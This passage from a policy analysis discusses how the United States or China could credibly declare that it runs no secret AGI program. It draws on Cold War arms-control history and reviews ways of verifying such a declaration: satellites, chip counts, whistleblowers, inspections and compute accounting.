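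A state that is gaining power has good reasons to behave well until it is strong enough not to, so its good behavior today is poor evidence of what it will do later. Patell and Guest think AGI would make this problem unusually severe. A government with overwhelming power might no longer care about its reputation for keeping its word, and American voters might not punish a president for deceiving China if the deception worked. The government's aims could also change, because power tempted it or because new leaders took over.

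Peaceful states may also refuse to send the most convincing signals because those signals make them vulnerable. A government with no secret program might turn away inspectors because it fears theft. A cheating government would turn them away too, so a rival could learn very little from a refusal.

A rival may not know why a state is cooperating. China might forgo a crash program to avoid a race, or because it did not have enough chips for the program. In the second case, American officials could reasonably expect China to change its mind once it had the chips.

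These difficulties are less serious if the rival is unsure how much danger it faces. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance that AGI can give one country a decisive advantage at 40 percent, the chance that the United States will then get it first at 50 percent, and the chance that it would use the advantage to destroy their government at 30 percent. Multiplying these invented numbers gives a 6 percent chance of disaster. If the leaders would consider attacking American data centers only when that chance exceeded 5 percent, the United States could bring it down to 4 percent by persuading them to lower the last estimate from 30 to 20 percent, without having to convince them that its intentions were pure.

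A declaration against secrecy could also raise the chance of disaster, because it reassures a rival only about what the state might be hiding. If the American list of sites showed a much larger program than Chinese leaders expected, they might raise the second number from 50 to 70 percent, and the chance of disaster would rise to 8.4 percent.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

The Soviet reaction to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) shows that a rival can see a program as a threat even when it is public. In March 1983 President Reagan announced on television that American scientists would look for a way to shoot down nuclear missiles, and he presented the effort as purely defensive. Four days later the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called it an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. There was some logic to this, since a country that could stop most of the missiles fired in retaliation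 would have less reason to fear starting a nuclear war.

Reagan offered to share SDI technology once it worked. When he repeated the offer at the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously because the United States would not even share dairy equipment. The two leaders came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

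Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, examined Soviet documents and found that officials soon identified cheaper responses to the American Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), including better missiles and anti-satellite weapons, and did not simply copy the program. SDI complicated arms control and did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop investing in missiles. The United States spent about $30 billion on SDI over the following decade and never deployed the shield that Reagan had described.

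Rivals could easily react in a similar way to an openly declared AGI program. Reagan at least described SDI as a shield he would share, whereas the commission wanted a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Aschenbrenner's idea of offering rivals a share of the benefits resembles Reagan's offer. A Chinese official could respond that the United States restricts chip sales, an answer much like Gorbachev's.

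SDI also gives some grounds for optimism. Once Soviet scientists had persuaded their leaders that the shield would be easy to defeat, Gorbachev stopped requiring limits on it before he would sign other agreements. In 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating their medium-range, ground-launched missiles. A rival that could see an American AGI program clearly might similarly conclude that it was less dangerous than it sounded.

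### Two American renunciations

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States had destroyed them by 1973. Ken Alibek, a Soviet weapons scientist who later became Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had merely hidden their program better. Alibek joined Biopreparat only in 1975, so he is a better witness to what the scientists told each other than to what Soviet leaders thought in 1969. But those leaders greatly expanded their own program after Nixon's announcement.

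Soviet officials had some reasons to doubt Nixon's promise to give up biological weapons. His advisers thought these weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons, so giving them up was a small sacrifice, and no foreign inspectors checked that the work had stopped. The United States may even have undermined its own promise. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported that US intelligence had used double agents to tell Moscow that a secret American biological program was continuing, apparently to make the Soviet Union waste money on research. A government that makes a declaration about AGI should therefore check whether its own intelligence agencies are telling rivals the opposite.

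Nixon's order also failed to reach every part of his government. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, even though Nixon had also ordered the destruction of toxin weapons. The agency's director at the time said he had not known about it. The amount was tiny compared with the stocks the military had destroyed, but a foreign government that found it in 1973 would probably have concluded that Nixon was lying.

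The withdrawals of 1991 went much better. On September 27 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its short-range, ground-launched nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to respond. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and by mid-1992 Russia had collected the tactical nuclear weapons stationed in other former Soviet republics. Together, the two countries withdrew many thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections.

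Three differences seem to help explain why Bush's promise worked better than Nixon's. Bush asked for specific steps in return, while Nixon had not made his decision depend on a Soviet response. Some of the results of Bush's promise were visible, such as bombers coming off alert. And the two governments already trusted each other more, partly because they had been inspecting each other's missile sites since 1988. Gorbachev also had his own reasons to agree, since a failed coup in August had made both governments worry about who controlled Soviet warheads. The size of the American sacrifice does not explain the difference. The weapons Bush gave up were also becoming less useful, since the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and a Soviet invasion of Western Europe was no longer a realistic threat.

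American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its 1991 promises, but without inspections they could not prove it. A declaration against secret AGI programs would be even harder to verify, because it is harder for a government to show that it never started a program than to show that it has removed weapons from a ship.

### Programs that rivals imagined

Governments have also raced against programs that were much weaker than they feared, or that did not exist. Scientists who had fled the Nazis urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. In June 1942, just as the Manhattan Project was starting, Germany gave up on building one in time to use in the war. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team captured documents in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. The Manhattan Project continued, and only one of its scientists,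 Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because the original reason for it was gone.

American belief in a missile gap in the late 1950s lasted partly because the Soviet Union encouraged it. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1959 that one factory was producing 250 missiles a year, when the Soviet Union had only a handful that could reach the United States. He wanted to look strong, but American leaders responded by building more missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The buildup continued after the fear behind it had gone because armed forces, companies and politicians had come to depend on it.

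People outside government can also start such fears. The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". Kanchwala (2026), summarizing the report in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, writes that the agencies found no evidence of such a program and that one official called the claim a "sales pitch" for government money. According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, Altman made the claim repeatedly.

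Futurism also describes a plan, discussed by OpenAI staff, to play governments against each other. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, reportedly compared it to a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to fund the company because refusing would be dangerous. OpenAI dropped the plan months later, after some employees threatened to quit. These accounts depend largely on memories of events years earlier, and the lack of evidence in 2017 does not prove that China had no program. But the people most able to warn a government about a rival's AGI program often work for companies that would profit from the warning.

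A Chinese declaration might not have stopped Altman from making his claim, since he could have said the declaration was false. If it had come with a list of sites and computing capacity, it would have helped officials test the claim. But a government could use such a list to frighten its rivals by exaggerating its AGI program, as Khrushchev exaggerated his missiles, so rivals would need to look for overstated figures as well as missing ones.

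### How Chinese officials have read American plans

Chinese leaders do not appear to have responded publicly in detail to the 2024 recommendation for an AGI program. China's foreign ministry routinely dismisses the commission's reports as biased. Most of the available evidence concerns how Chinese officials and scholars interpret American AI policy in general.

Chinese leaders seem to see American technology policy mainly as an effort to hold China back. Three days before the commission published its recommendation, Xi used his last meeting with President Biden to criticize "small yard, high fences", the American policy of strict controls on a limited set of technologies, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organization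 for cooperation on AI. Leaders with this view could easily see an American AGI program as another attempt at monopoly.

Chinese military researchers also tend to treat American companies as part of the American state. Patell and Guest cite research finding that, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, these military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American national power. An American declaration that covered only government laboratories might therefore do little to reassure them.

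Other parts of the US government may also act against promises made by American leaders. Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from Beijing* (2025) reports that senior Chinese officials described a "good cop, bad cop" pattern to a delegation. The officials would leave a meeting with Trump or Bessent believing they had a plan, then face unexpected measures from another agency, usually the Commerce Department. By late 2025 they seemed to think they were dealing only with the good cops. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order suspending foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models may have made them less confident.

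### The argument over Chinese intentions

American officials have a similar problem reading China. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of a US-China race powerful but misleading. It argues that American companies are pursuing superintelligence, while China's strategy puts long-term development first. China's official plans support this view. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, for example, aims for adoption of AI devices and software agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets are for spreading the technology through the economy, and a country could meet them without building AGI.

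Some Chinese companies say they want AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the company's first priority in February 2025, and the founder of DeepSeek has described it as his goal. People who cite these statements conclude that China is racing to build AGI, while people who cite the government's stated plans conclude that it is not. People could disagree about the United States in the same way, because its companies openly pursue AGI but its government has no known program to build it.

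If China has no secret AGI program, it would give up little by promising not to start one. The promise would still have some value, because it and its disclosures would be harder for China to make if it did have a program. But Americans who already think China is racing would probably suspect a trick, and those who think it is not would learn little, so the declaration would matter most to people who are unsure.

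### The US-China talks on AI

The United States and China could exchange declarations through an official channel they created for other purposes. They held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that both the White House statement and the official Chinese summary included this point, but that it was unclear whether any further talks would follow.

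Trump and Xi took up the subject again at the White House in September 2026 and agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents and to begin the wider dialogue. They seemed to want different things from it. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* quotes Xi as saying that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. Trump said before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

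On November 10 Bessent said the American side saw the dialogue partly as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. Preventing misunderstanding is also the best argument for a declaration against secret programs. But the agenda he described included nothing about secret programs, and he warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

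The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Trump told other leaders before the meeting that the United States would not allow any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two sides were due to work out the details of the incident channel that day. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said a day earlier that the lack of global rules posed an "enormous risk".

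The American and Chinese accounts of what followed are compatible but quite different. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that the agreement on human involvement in military decisions also meant that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports only Xi's general appeal to Trump about safety and human control, and mentions no specific agreement about the armed forces.

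VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. It is therefore weaker than the Lima commitment, which both governments put in writing. VOA also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the agreement but says commanders under pressure may simply follow a machine's advice unless the two sides define which decisions belong to humans. A vague promise about secret AGI programs would have the same defect.

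Trump's remarks after the meeting would have been hard for a Chinese official to interpret. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations. Trump also repeated that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence). Bessent said the United States had to stay ahead and called Chinese models dangerous. He saw no contradiction, because he regarded the race and the agreement on military decisions as separate matters.

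A declaration would be harder to separate from the race, because it would restrict how each government could compete. That may be why neither side appears to have put one on the agenda. The next opportunity may be the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the two leaders are expected to meet again.

### What would make a declaration more believable

The drafter should look for commitments that are easy for an honest government to keep and would hinder a cheating one. Good examples include disclosing sites and letting inspectors choose what to examine. Several others concern how the government runs its own affairs.

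The United States could promise not to use its most restrictive forms of secrecy for AGI. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive work in special access programs. The secretary of defense can "waive" the normal reporting rules for some of these, so that only the leaders of the relevant congressional committees and a few of their staff are told. Patell and Guest suggest barring waivers for programs based on powerful AI and tightening the rules that sometimes let presidents delay telling Congress about covert operations. If more members of Congress had to be told about a secret AGI program, more people could object to it or reveal it. A Chinese reader might still doubt that Congress would object, and could take the new rules as a sign that weapons based on powerful AI were coming.

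China has no independent legislature to play the same role, so it would have to rely more on outside checks. A fair agreement might therefore set different requirements for the two countries.

Officials also need to avoid contradicting the declaration. CSET warns that signals sent together can reinforce or undermine each other, and that private companies may send signals their government does not intend. If a president promised to run no secret program and then described AI as a race that only one country could win, rivals would have a reason to ignore the promise. The president cannot control what company executives say, but could ask the largest AI companies to publish matching statements that they are not doing covered work in secret for the state.

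Because leaders cannot bind their successors, each new head of government should reaffirm the declaration soon after taking office. Biden made his nuclear promise with Xi with two months left in office, which limited what China could learn from it about American policy. If a new leader refused to reaffirm the declaration, rivals would also have an early warning.

A more ambitious proposal from Patell and Guest is for a state to put up something valuable that it would lose if it cheated. For example, it could keep many AI chips in a neutral country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them after a proven breach. The host would need to be strong enough to refuse the owner's demands, and a government about to reach AGI might consider the loss trivial. Patell and Guest consider the idea far outside what the United States would accept today.

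Patell and Guest note that a declaration may need to reassure a rival only until the rival catches up or the strategic situation changes. Five years without a secret program could be valuable even if neither side trusted the other to renew the promise.

### If only one side makes it

A state could make a declaration alone without taking the risks of disarming alone. A state that stopped building AGI while its rival continued might fall permanently behind, but one that gave up only secrecy could continue its public work at full speed and would mainly lose the chance to surprise its rival. In Jervis's framework, it would lose fairly little if the rival cheated. That makes a first move more reasonable, but it also gives the rival less to gain by responding.

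Gorbachev's halt to Soviet nuclear tests shows how much a country can achieve by acting alone. He stopped testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, calling the offer propaganda from a country that had just finished a series of tests. In 1986 Gorbachev also let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismic sensors near the main Soviet test site. The House of Representatives voted that summer to restrict American testing, but the measure did not become law. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after a pause of about 18 months.

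Gorbachev did not get the result he wanted, but by allowing the sensors, he showed that the Soviet Union would accept monitoring on its own territory, which earlier Soviet governments had resisted. The two countries later agreed on joint experiments to measure each other's tests. A one-sided AGI declaration could similarly help establish what visits and data exchanges would look like, even if the other government ignored it at first.

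The effect would depend on which country went first. The United States would reveal less than China by listing its sites, so Chinese officials might see an American declaration as a token gesture unless it covered classified work. American officials would find a detailed Chinese list harder to dismiss, though they could still attribute it to China's shortage of chips. Those who share Kuiken's view that a Chinese program might be well hidden would want inspections before they changed their minds.

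Whichever government went first would do best to follow Bush's example from 1991. It could publish its first list of sites, say exactly what it wanted from its rival, and promise to review its policy after a year. If the rival did nothing, the government could stop publishing the more sensitive details, such as the share of each site that state bodies use, while keeping its promise not to run a secret program. It would then still have something to offer if the rival changed its mind.

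## Checking the declaration and answering a suspected breach

A rival can check some parts of a declaration on its own, but can check others only if the declaring state gives access to its buildings or computers. The methods available in 2026 are best at finding large sites that a state has left off its list. They are poor at detecting covert use, so finding no violation is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems.

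A state could break its declaration by omitting a site, understating a listed site's capacity, or running a secret AGI program inside a listed site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system of checks is only about as good as its weakest part, because a cheating state will choose the breach its rivals are least likely to detect.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation each needs. The table lists the main options in roughly that order.

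| Means of checking | Undeclared site | Understated scale | Covert use | Readiness in 2026 | What the checked state must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public records and purchases | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | In use | Nothing |
| National technical means | Often, if the site is large | Roughly | Only through spies or intercepted messages | In use | Nothing |
| Chip sales and inventories | Can suggest that one exists, but not where | National total, roughly | No | Estimates exist, but no full register | Nothing for estimates; open its records for an exact count |
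| Whistleblowers and interviews | If someone talks | If someone talks | If someone talks | Under a year to set up | Nothing for asylum offers; give access to staff for interviews |
| Visits | Only if inspectors can go to unlisted places | Yes | Rarely | Methods exist; each visit needs consent | Admit inspectors |
| Technical checks on computing | No | Yes | Yes, once the methods work | Small pilots | Install devices and keep detailed logs |

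### Records, satellites and spies

Foreign analysts can start with company accounts, job advertisements, grid applications and purchasing notices. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking whether a stated activity makes sense. For example, a large AI company that claimed to be using $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations would deserve a closer look. Customs and bank records can reveal more, though a buyer can hide behind shell companies. Public records are least useful when a government controls what its country publishes.

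Satellites can find most large new sites, but researchers disagree about how small a site satellites can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide the site. That seems optimistic, since Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites under 100 megawatts. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source study of a program that classifies data centers, and recognizing a data center is easier than knowing where to look for one. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a state trying to hide its chips could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100 equivalents.

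Putting the chips on the seabed might hide them from satellites entirely. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easily such sites could be detected. But Baker and colleagues observe that few companies have built an underwater data center, so a state would probably have to hire one of them, and that company's staff could then report the project.

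Spies and intercepted messages are the only national technical means likely to reveal covert use. They have a good record in nuclear inspection, where the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, but they are unreliable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a state acting alone can learn the broad outline of a rival's computing but cannot reliably tell what the computers are doing.

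A declaring state can make this monitoring easier while giving up little. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* borrows a promise from the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, in which each side agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means. A declaration could include the same promise and add that the state will not put roofs over cooling equipment to hide it from satellites.

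### Counting chips

Few companies make advanced AI chips, and only three make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, so analysts can estimate how many chips exist. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

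They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but the limit is not very reassuring. If the missing chips were as fast as H100s, a million would be nearly seven times the 145,000 a state needs for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is.

Rivals can compare the national total in a declaration with their own estimate. Suppose they think a country has 2 million H100 equivalents, give or take 10 percent, and the country declares 1.8 million. The gap of 200,000 could be an error in the estimate, or it could be hidden chips, 55,000 more than the training run needs. Chip counts are therefore better for ruling out a very large program than for detecting a medium-sized one. They are even less reliable for a country that makes its own chips, as China does.

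A register that followed each new chip from the factory to its data center would reduce the error. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is technically possible today because chip production is concentrated. If it worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the register began. But the register would need the cooperation of chipmakers and their governments, which a single state's declaration could not require.

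### People who know

Insiders can reveal any kind of breach. Baker and colleagues report that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. Many others might notice a secret program, including the people who buy the chips, run the cooling or guard the doors.

The chance that someone reports a program depends heavily on how many people know what it is. If each of 100 people had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 63 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. A state can lower the chance further by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. It may also need fewer researchers as AI systems do more of the research, though it would still need people to build and run the data center.

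Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that governments could set up whistleblower programs and interviews of AI staff in under a year. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A secret state program would pay no penalties, so a foreign government would have to fund the rewards.

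Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A rival state can do this without the declaring state's permission, but it may first need to change its asylum law, which may not cover people who expose AI programs.

A whistleblower under close surveillance may have no safe way to contact anyone. Baker and colleagues propose that employees take turns visiting a nearby office guarded by foreign inspectors. If every visit lasted equally long, the employer could not tell who had reported something. But even an honest government might refuse this arrangement for fear of spies.

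A declaring state could more easily accept some of Scher's other ideas. At least five employees from different parts of an organization could sign a statement that it is doing no forbidden work, so a false statement would require more people to lie. The head of government could also order every official to report any secret AGI program, even one that a superior had authorized. In 1973, the director of the CIA similarly ordered employees to report any activity outside the agency's charter.

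### Visits

Visits are a good way to catch a state that understates a site's size, because managed access lets inspectors count chips without learning how the models work. New START, a treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed 18 inspections a year. A country with 50 listed data centers could accept a similar number of inspections and let its rival choose the sites.

Inspectors can learn more if they visit during construction. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants while they are being built, to make sure they have no hidden rooms, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers.

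To find an undeclared site, inspectors need permission to visit places the state has not listed. Scher proposes international search warrants, approved by a judge the host country has accepted. A state that has only made a declaration might offer two or three visits a year to unlisted places, excluding a few military sites. Rivals would wonder about the excluded sites, but they could still look in old factories and office parks.

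Visits reveal little about covert use, since the operator can pause a secret training run before the inspectors arrive and resume it when they leave. Inspectors stationed on site permanently would make this harder. The United States has kept full-time inspectors at each of its nuclear power plants since 1978, but they work for its own government. Few states would let a rival's officials stay in their best data centers all year.

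### Checking what the chips compute

Technical checks could eventually detect covert use by accounting for all the computing at a declared site. One version would work like this:

1. The operator keeps a record of the site's work, including the code, the data and intermediate copies of each model.
2. Inspectors choose random pieces of that work and rerun them on a small computer that both sides trust. The results should match the operator's record.
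3. Power meters, or devices attached to the cables between chips, measure how much computing the site did.
4. If the site did much more computing than the recorded work required, the operator has to explain the difference.

The trusted computer could be built to release little more than a pass or a fail, so that inspectors never saw the models.

A run of 5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days would take only about 13 percent of Colossus 2's computing power, so a method with a 15 percent error could miss it. Baker and colleagues think that measuring chips from the outside will suit agreements where fairly large errors are acceptable. Features built into the chips could be more precise, but current versions are probably hackable.

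In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics chips that slowed down when they detected Ethereum mining. Miners had found ways around the limit by the following year, and a government trying to get around a similar limit would have far more money and skill.

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the work a year later. Amodo, an engineering firm, was building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, another company, was letting a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including the failures. Both companies have an interest in promoting the technology, and even by their own account the work covers a few racks, while the largest sites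 have the equivalent of a million H100 chips.

### What a clean year is worth

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state has a secret AGI program. In a year, the rival's checks would catch 80 percent of such programs and raise a false alarm about 5 percent of honest states. These invented numbers illustrate how to interpret the result of the checks.

Out of 1,000 cases like this one, 100 would involve a secret program, and the checks would catch 80 of those and miss 20. In the other 900, the state would be honest, and the checks would raise 45 false alarms. The rival would therefore see 875 clean results, 20 of which hide a program, so a clean year lowers the chance of a secret program from 10 percent to about 2 percent. It would also see 125 alarms, of which 80 are real, so even with fairly good checks, an alarm raises the chance only to 64 percent.

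If the checks could detect only sites and caught 30 percent of programs, they would miss 70 of the 100. A year without an alarm would then leave the chance of a secret program at about 8 percent, and an alarm would raise it to only 40 percent. This case is probably closer to what a rival could achieve in 2026, since the checks that would reveal covert use are not ready.

More years of clean checks would lower the chance of a secret program only up to a point. If half of all secret programs were inside declared sites, where these checks cannot find them, the chance would never fall below about 5 percent.

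People who start with different beliefs will also react differently to the same alarm. With the better checks, an official who thought a breach was 2 percent likely before the alarm would raise that to 25 percent and conclude that the alarm was probably false. A colleague who started at 50 percent would rise to 94 percent and might want to respond at once. A government should therefore decide how it will investigate an alarm before it receives one.

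### After an alarm

A private query is the best first step, because an honest state can explain itself without embarrassment and its rival does not have to reveal how it became suspicious. In 1973 American analysts saw what looked like extra missile silos in the Soviet Union, which would have broken an arms agreement. The United States raised the matter privately in a commission the two countries had set up for such questions. Soviet officials replied that the structures were launch-control centers, and further intelligence eventually persuaded the Americans this was true. The United States and China could use their new channel for AI incidents to ask similar questions.

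If the first answer is unsatisfactory, the rival can formally request an explanation that it can check. If the state says the building is a steelworks, production figures, electricity bills and the names of customers would help more than the bare claim, because a false account would have to agree with satellite data and trade records. Baker and colleagues suggest concentrating further checks on the suspicious site at this stage.

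The next step is to visit the suspected site. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant underground at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, an American team went there in May 1999 and found mostly empty tunnels. The visit cleared up that suspicion, though North Korea had other nuclear secrets.

A visit can change a rival's estimate of the chance that a secret program exists. Suppose a visit would find evidence 70 percent of the time if there were a program and 5 percent of the time if there were not. If the rival put the chance at 64 percent after the alarm, a visit that found evidence would raise it to about 96 percent, and one that found nothing would lower it to about 36 percent. The host would need to admit the visitors quickly, because a delay could give it time to remove the evidence.

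In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues suggest demanding that the operator turn off the suspicious chips during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, shutting down 145,000 H100s would cost about $7 million a day. An honest government could afford this for a week to prevent a crisis.

A public charge should come only after these steps, because it makes both governments less willing to back down. The accuser should publish enough evidence for other countries to judge the charge. Commercial satellite images are useful because publishing them does not expose a spy. The accuser should also specify whether the state or only a company seems responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government can help show its good faith by reporting violations on its own territory before others find them.

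If the charge is convincing and the other state does not stop, the accuser can release itself from its own promise, either all at once or in stages. It could first stop publishing details of its sites, then suspend visits, and finally give up the promise against secret programs.

Past arms control disputes have lasted years. The United States privately raised its concerns about a banned Russian missile in 2013, made the charge public in 2014 and left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. A large AI training run may take only two weeks, so a declaration should set deadlines, such as 14 days for an answer and another 14 for a visit, and treat a missed deadline as a reason to move to the next step.

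### False alarms and false accusations

With a 5 percent annual false-alarm rate, an honest state would have about a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm during a five-year declaration. Most would take only some time and a visit to resolve. But a rival that believed a false alarm might start its own crash program, and the honest state might then feel obliged to respond. If false alarms are frequent, officials may also begin to ignore alarms and miss a real breach.

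Rewards for whistleblowers can produce false reports. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government relied partly on an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. He later admitted lying. Baker and colleagues recommend paying whistleblowers only after someone has independently confirmed what they reported. Governments should be equally careful about acting on an unconfirmed report.

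Some accusations may be deliberately false. A government could accuse a rival to create an excuse for starting its own secret program, to get its experts into the rival's best data centers, or to make the rival waste time and reveal how its security works. Companies that want public money also have reasons to exaggerate, as the story of Altman's warnings about China suggests.

An annual limit on visits would reduce this kind of abuse. The host could also require the accuser to admit visitors to one of its own comparable sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger safeguard, since a three-quarters majority of its executive council can stop a challenge inspection that it considers frivolous or abusive.

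### Without a treaty

A declaration that one state makes alone has no such council. Nobody else has a right to inspect the state, and it can refuse a visit without breaking a promise unless its declaration offered visits. Harack and colleagues set aside declarations of intent because other states can verify actions and their results, but not intentions. The sentence "we will not start a secret AGI program" is therefore much harder to check than the list of sites published with it.

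The rules about release also differ. Under a treaty, a serious breach by one party can entitle the others to suspend their own obligations. If only one state has made a declaration, its rival could run a secret AGI program without breaking any promise. The text should therefore specify whether discovering such a program would release the state from its own promise. A clause might read:

> If [State] has evidence that another state is running a secret AGI program, it will first ask that state about it privately and allow 14 days for a reply. If the reply does not resolve the matter, it will request a visit within another 14 days. [State] may then publish its evidence and, after 60 days' notice, suspend this declaration. It will restore the declaration if the evidence proves false.

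The period is 60 days, rather than the 12 months' notice in the sample declaration, because a state that had found a real program would not want to wait a year. A shorter period also makes the clause easier to abuse, because the state would be judging its own evidence. The state could address this by promising to show the evidence to a panel of experts from neutral countries before the suspension took effect. The experts could not stop the suspension, but their review might deter a government with a weak case.
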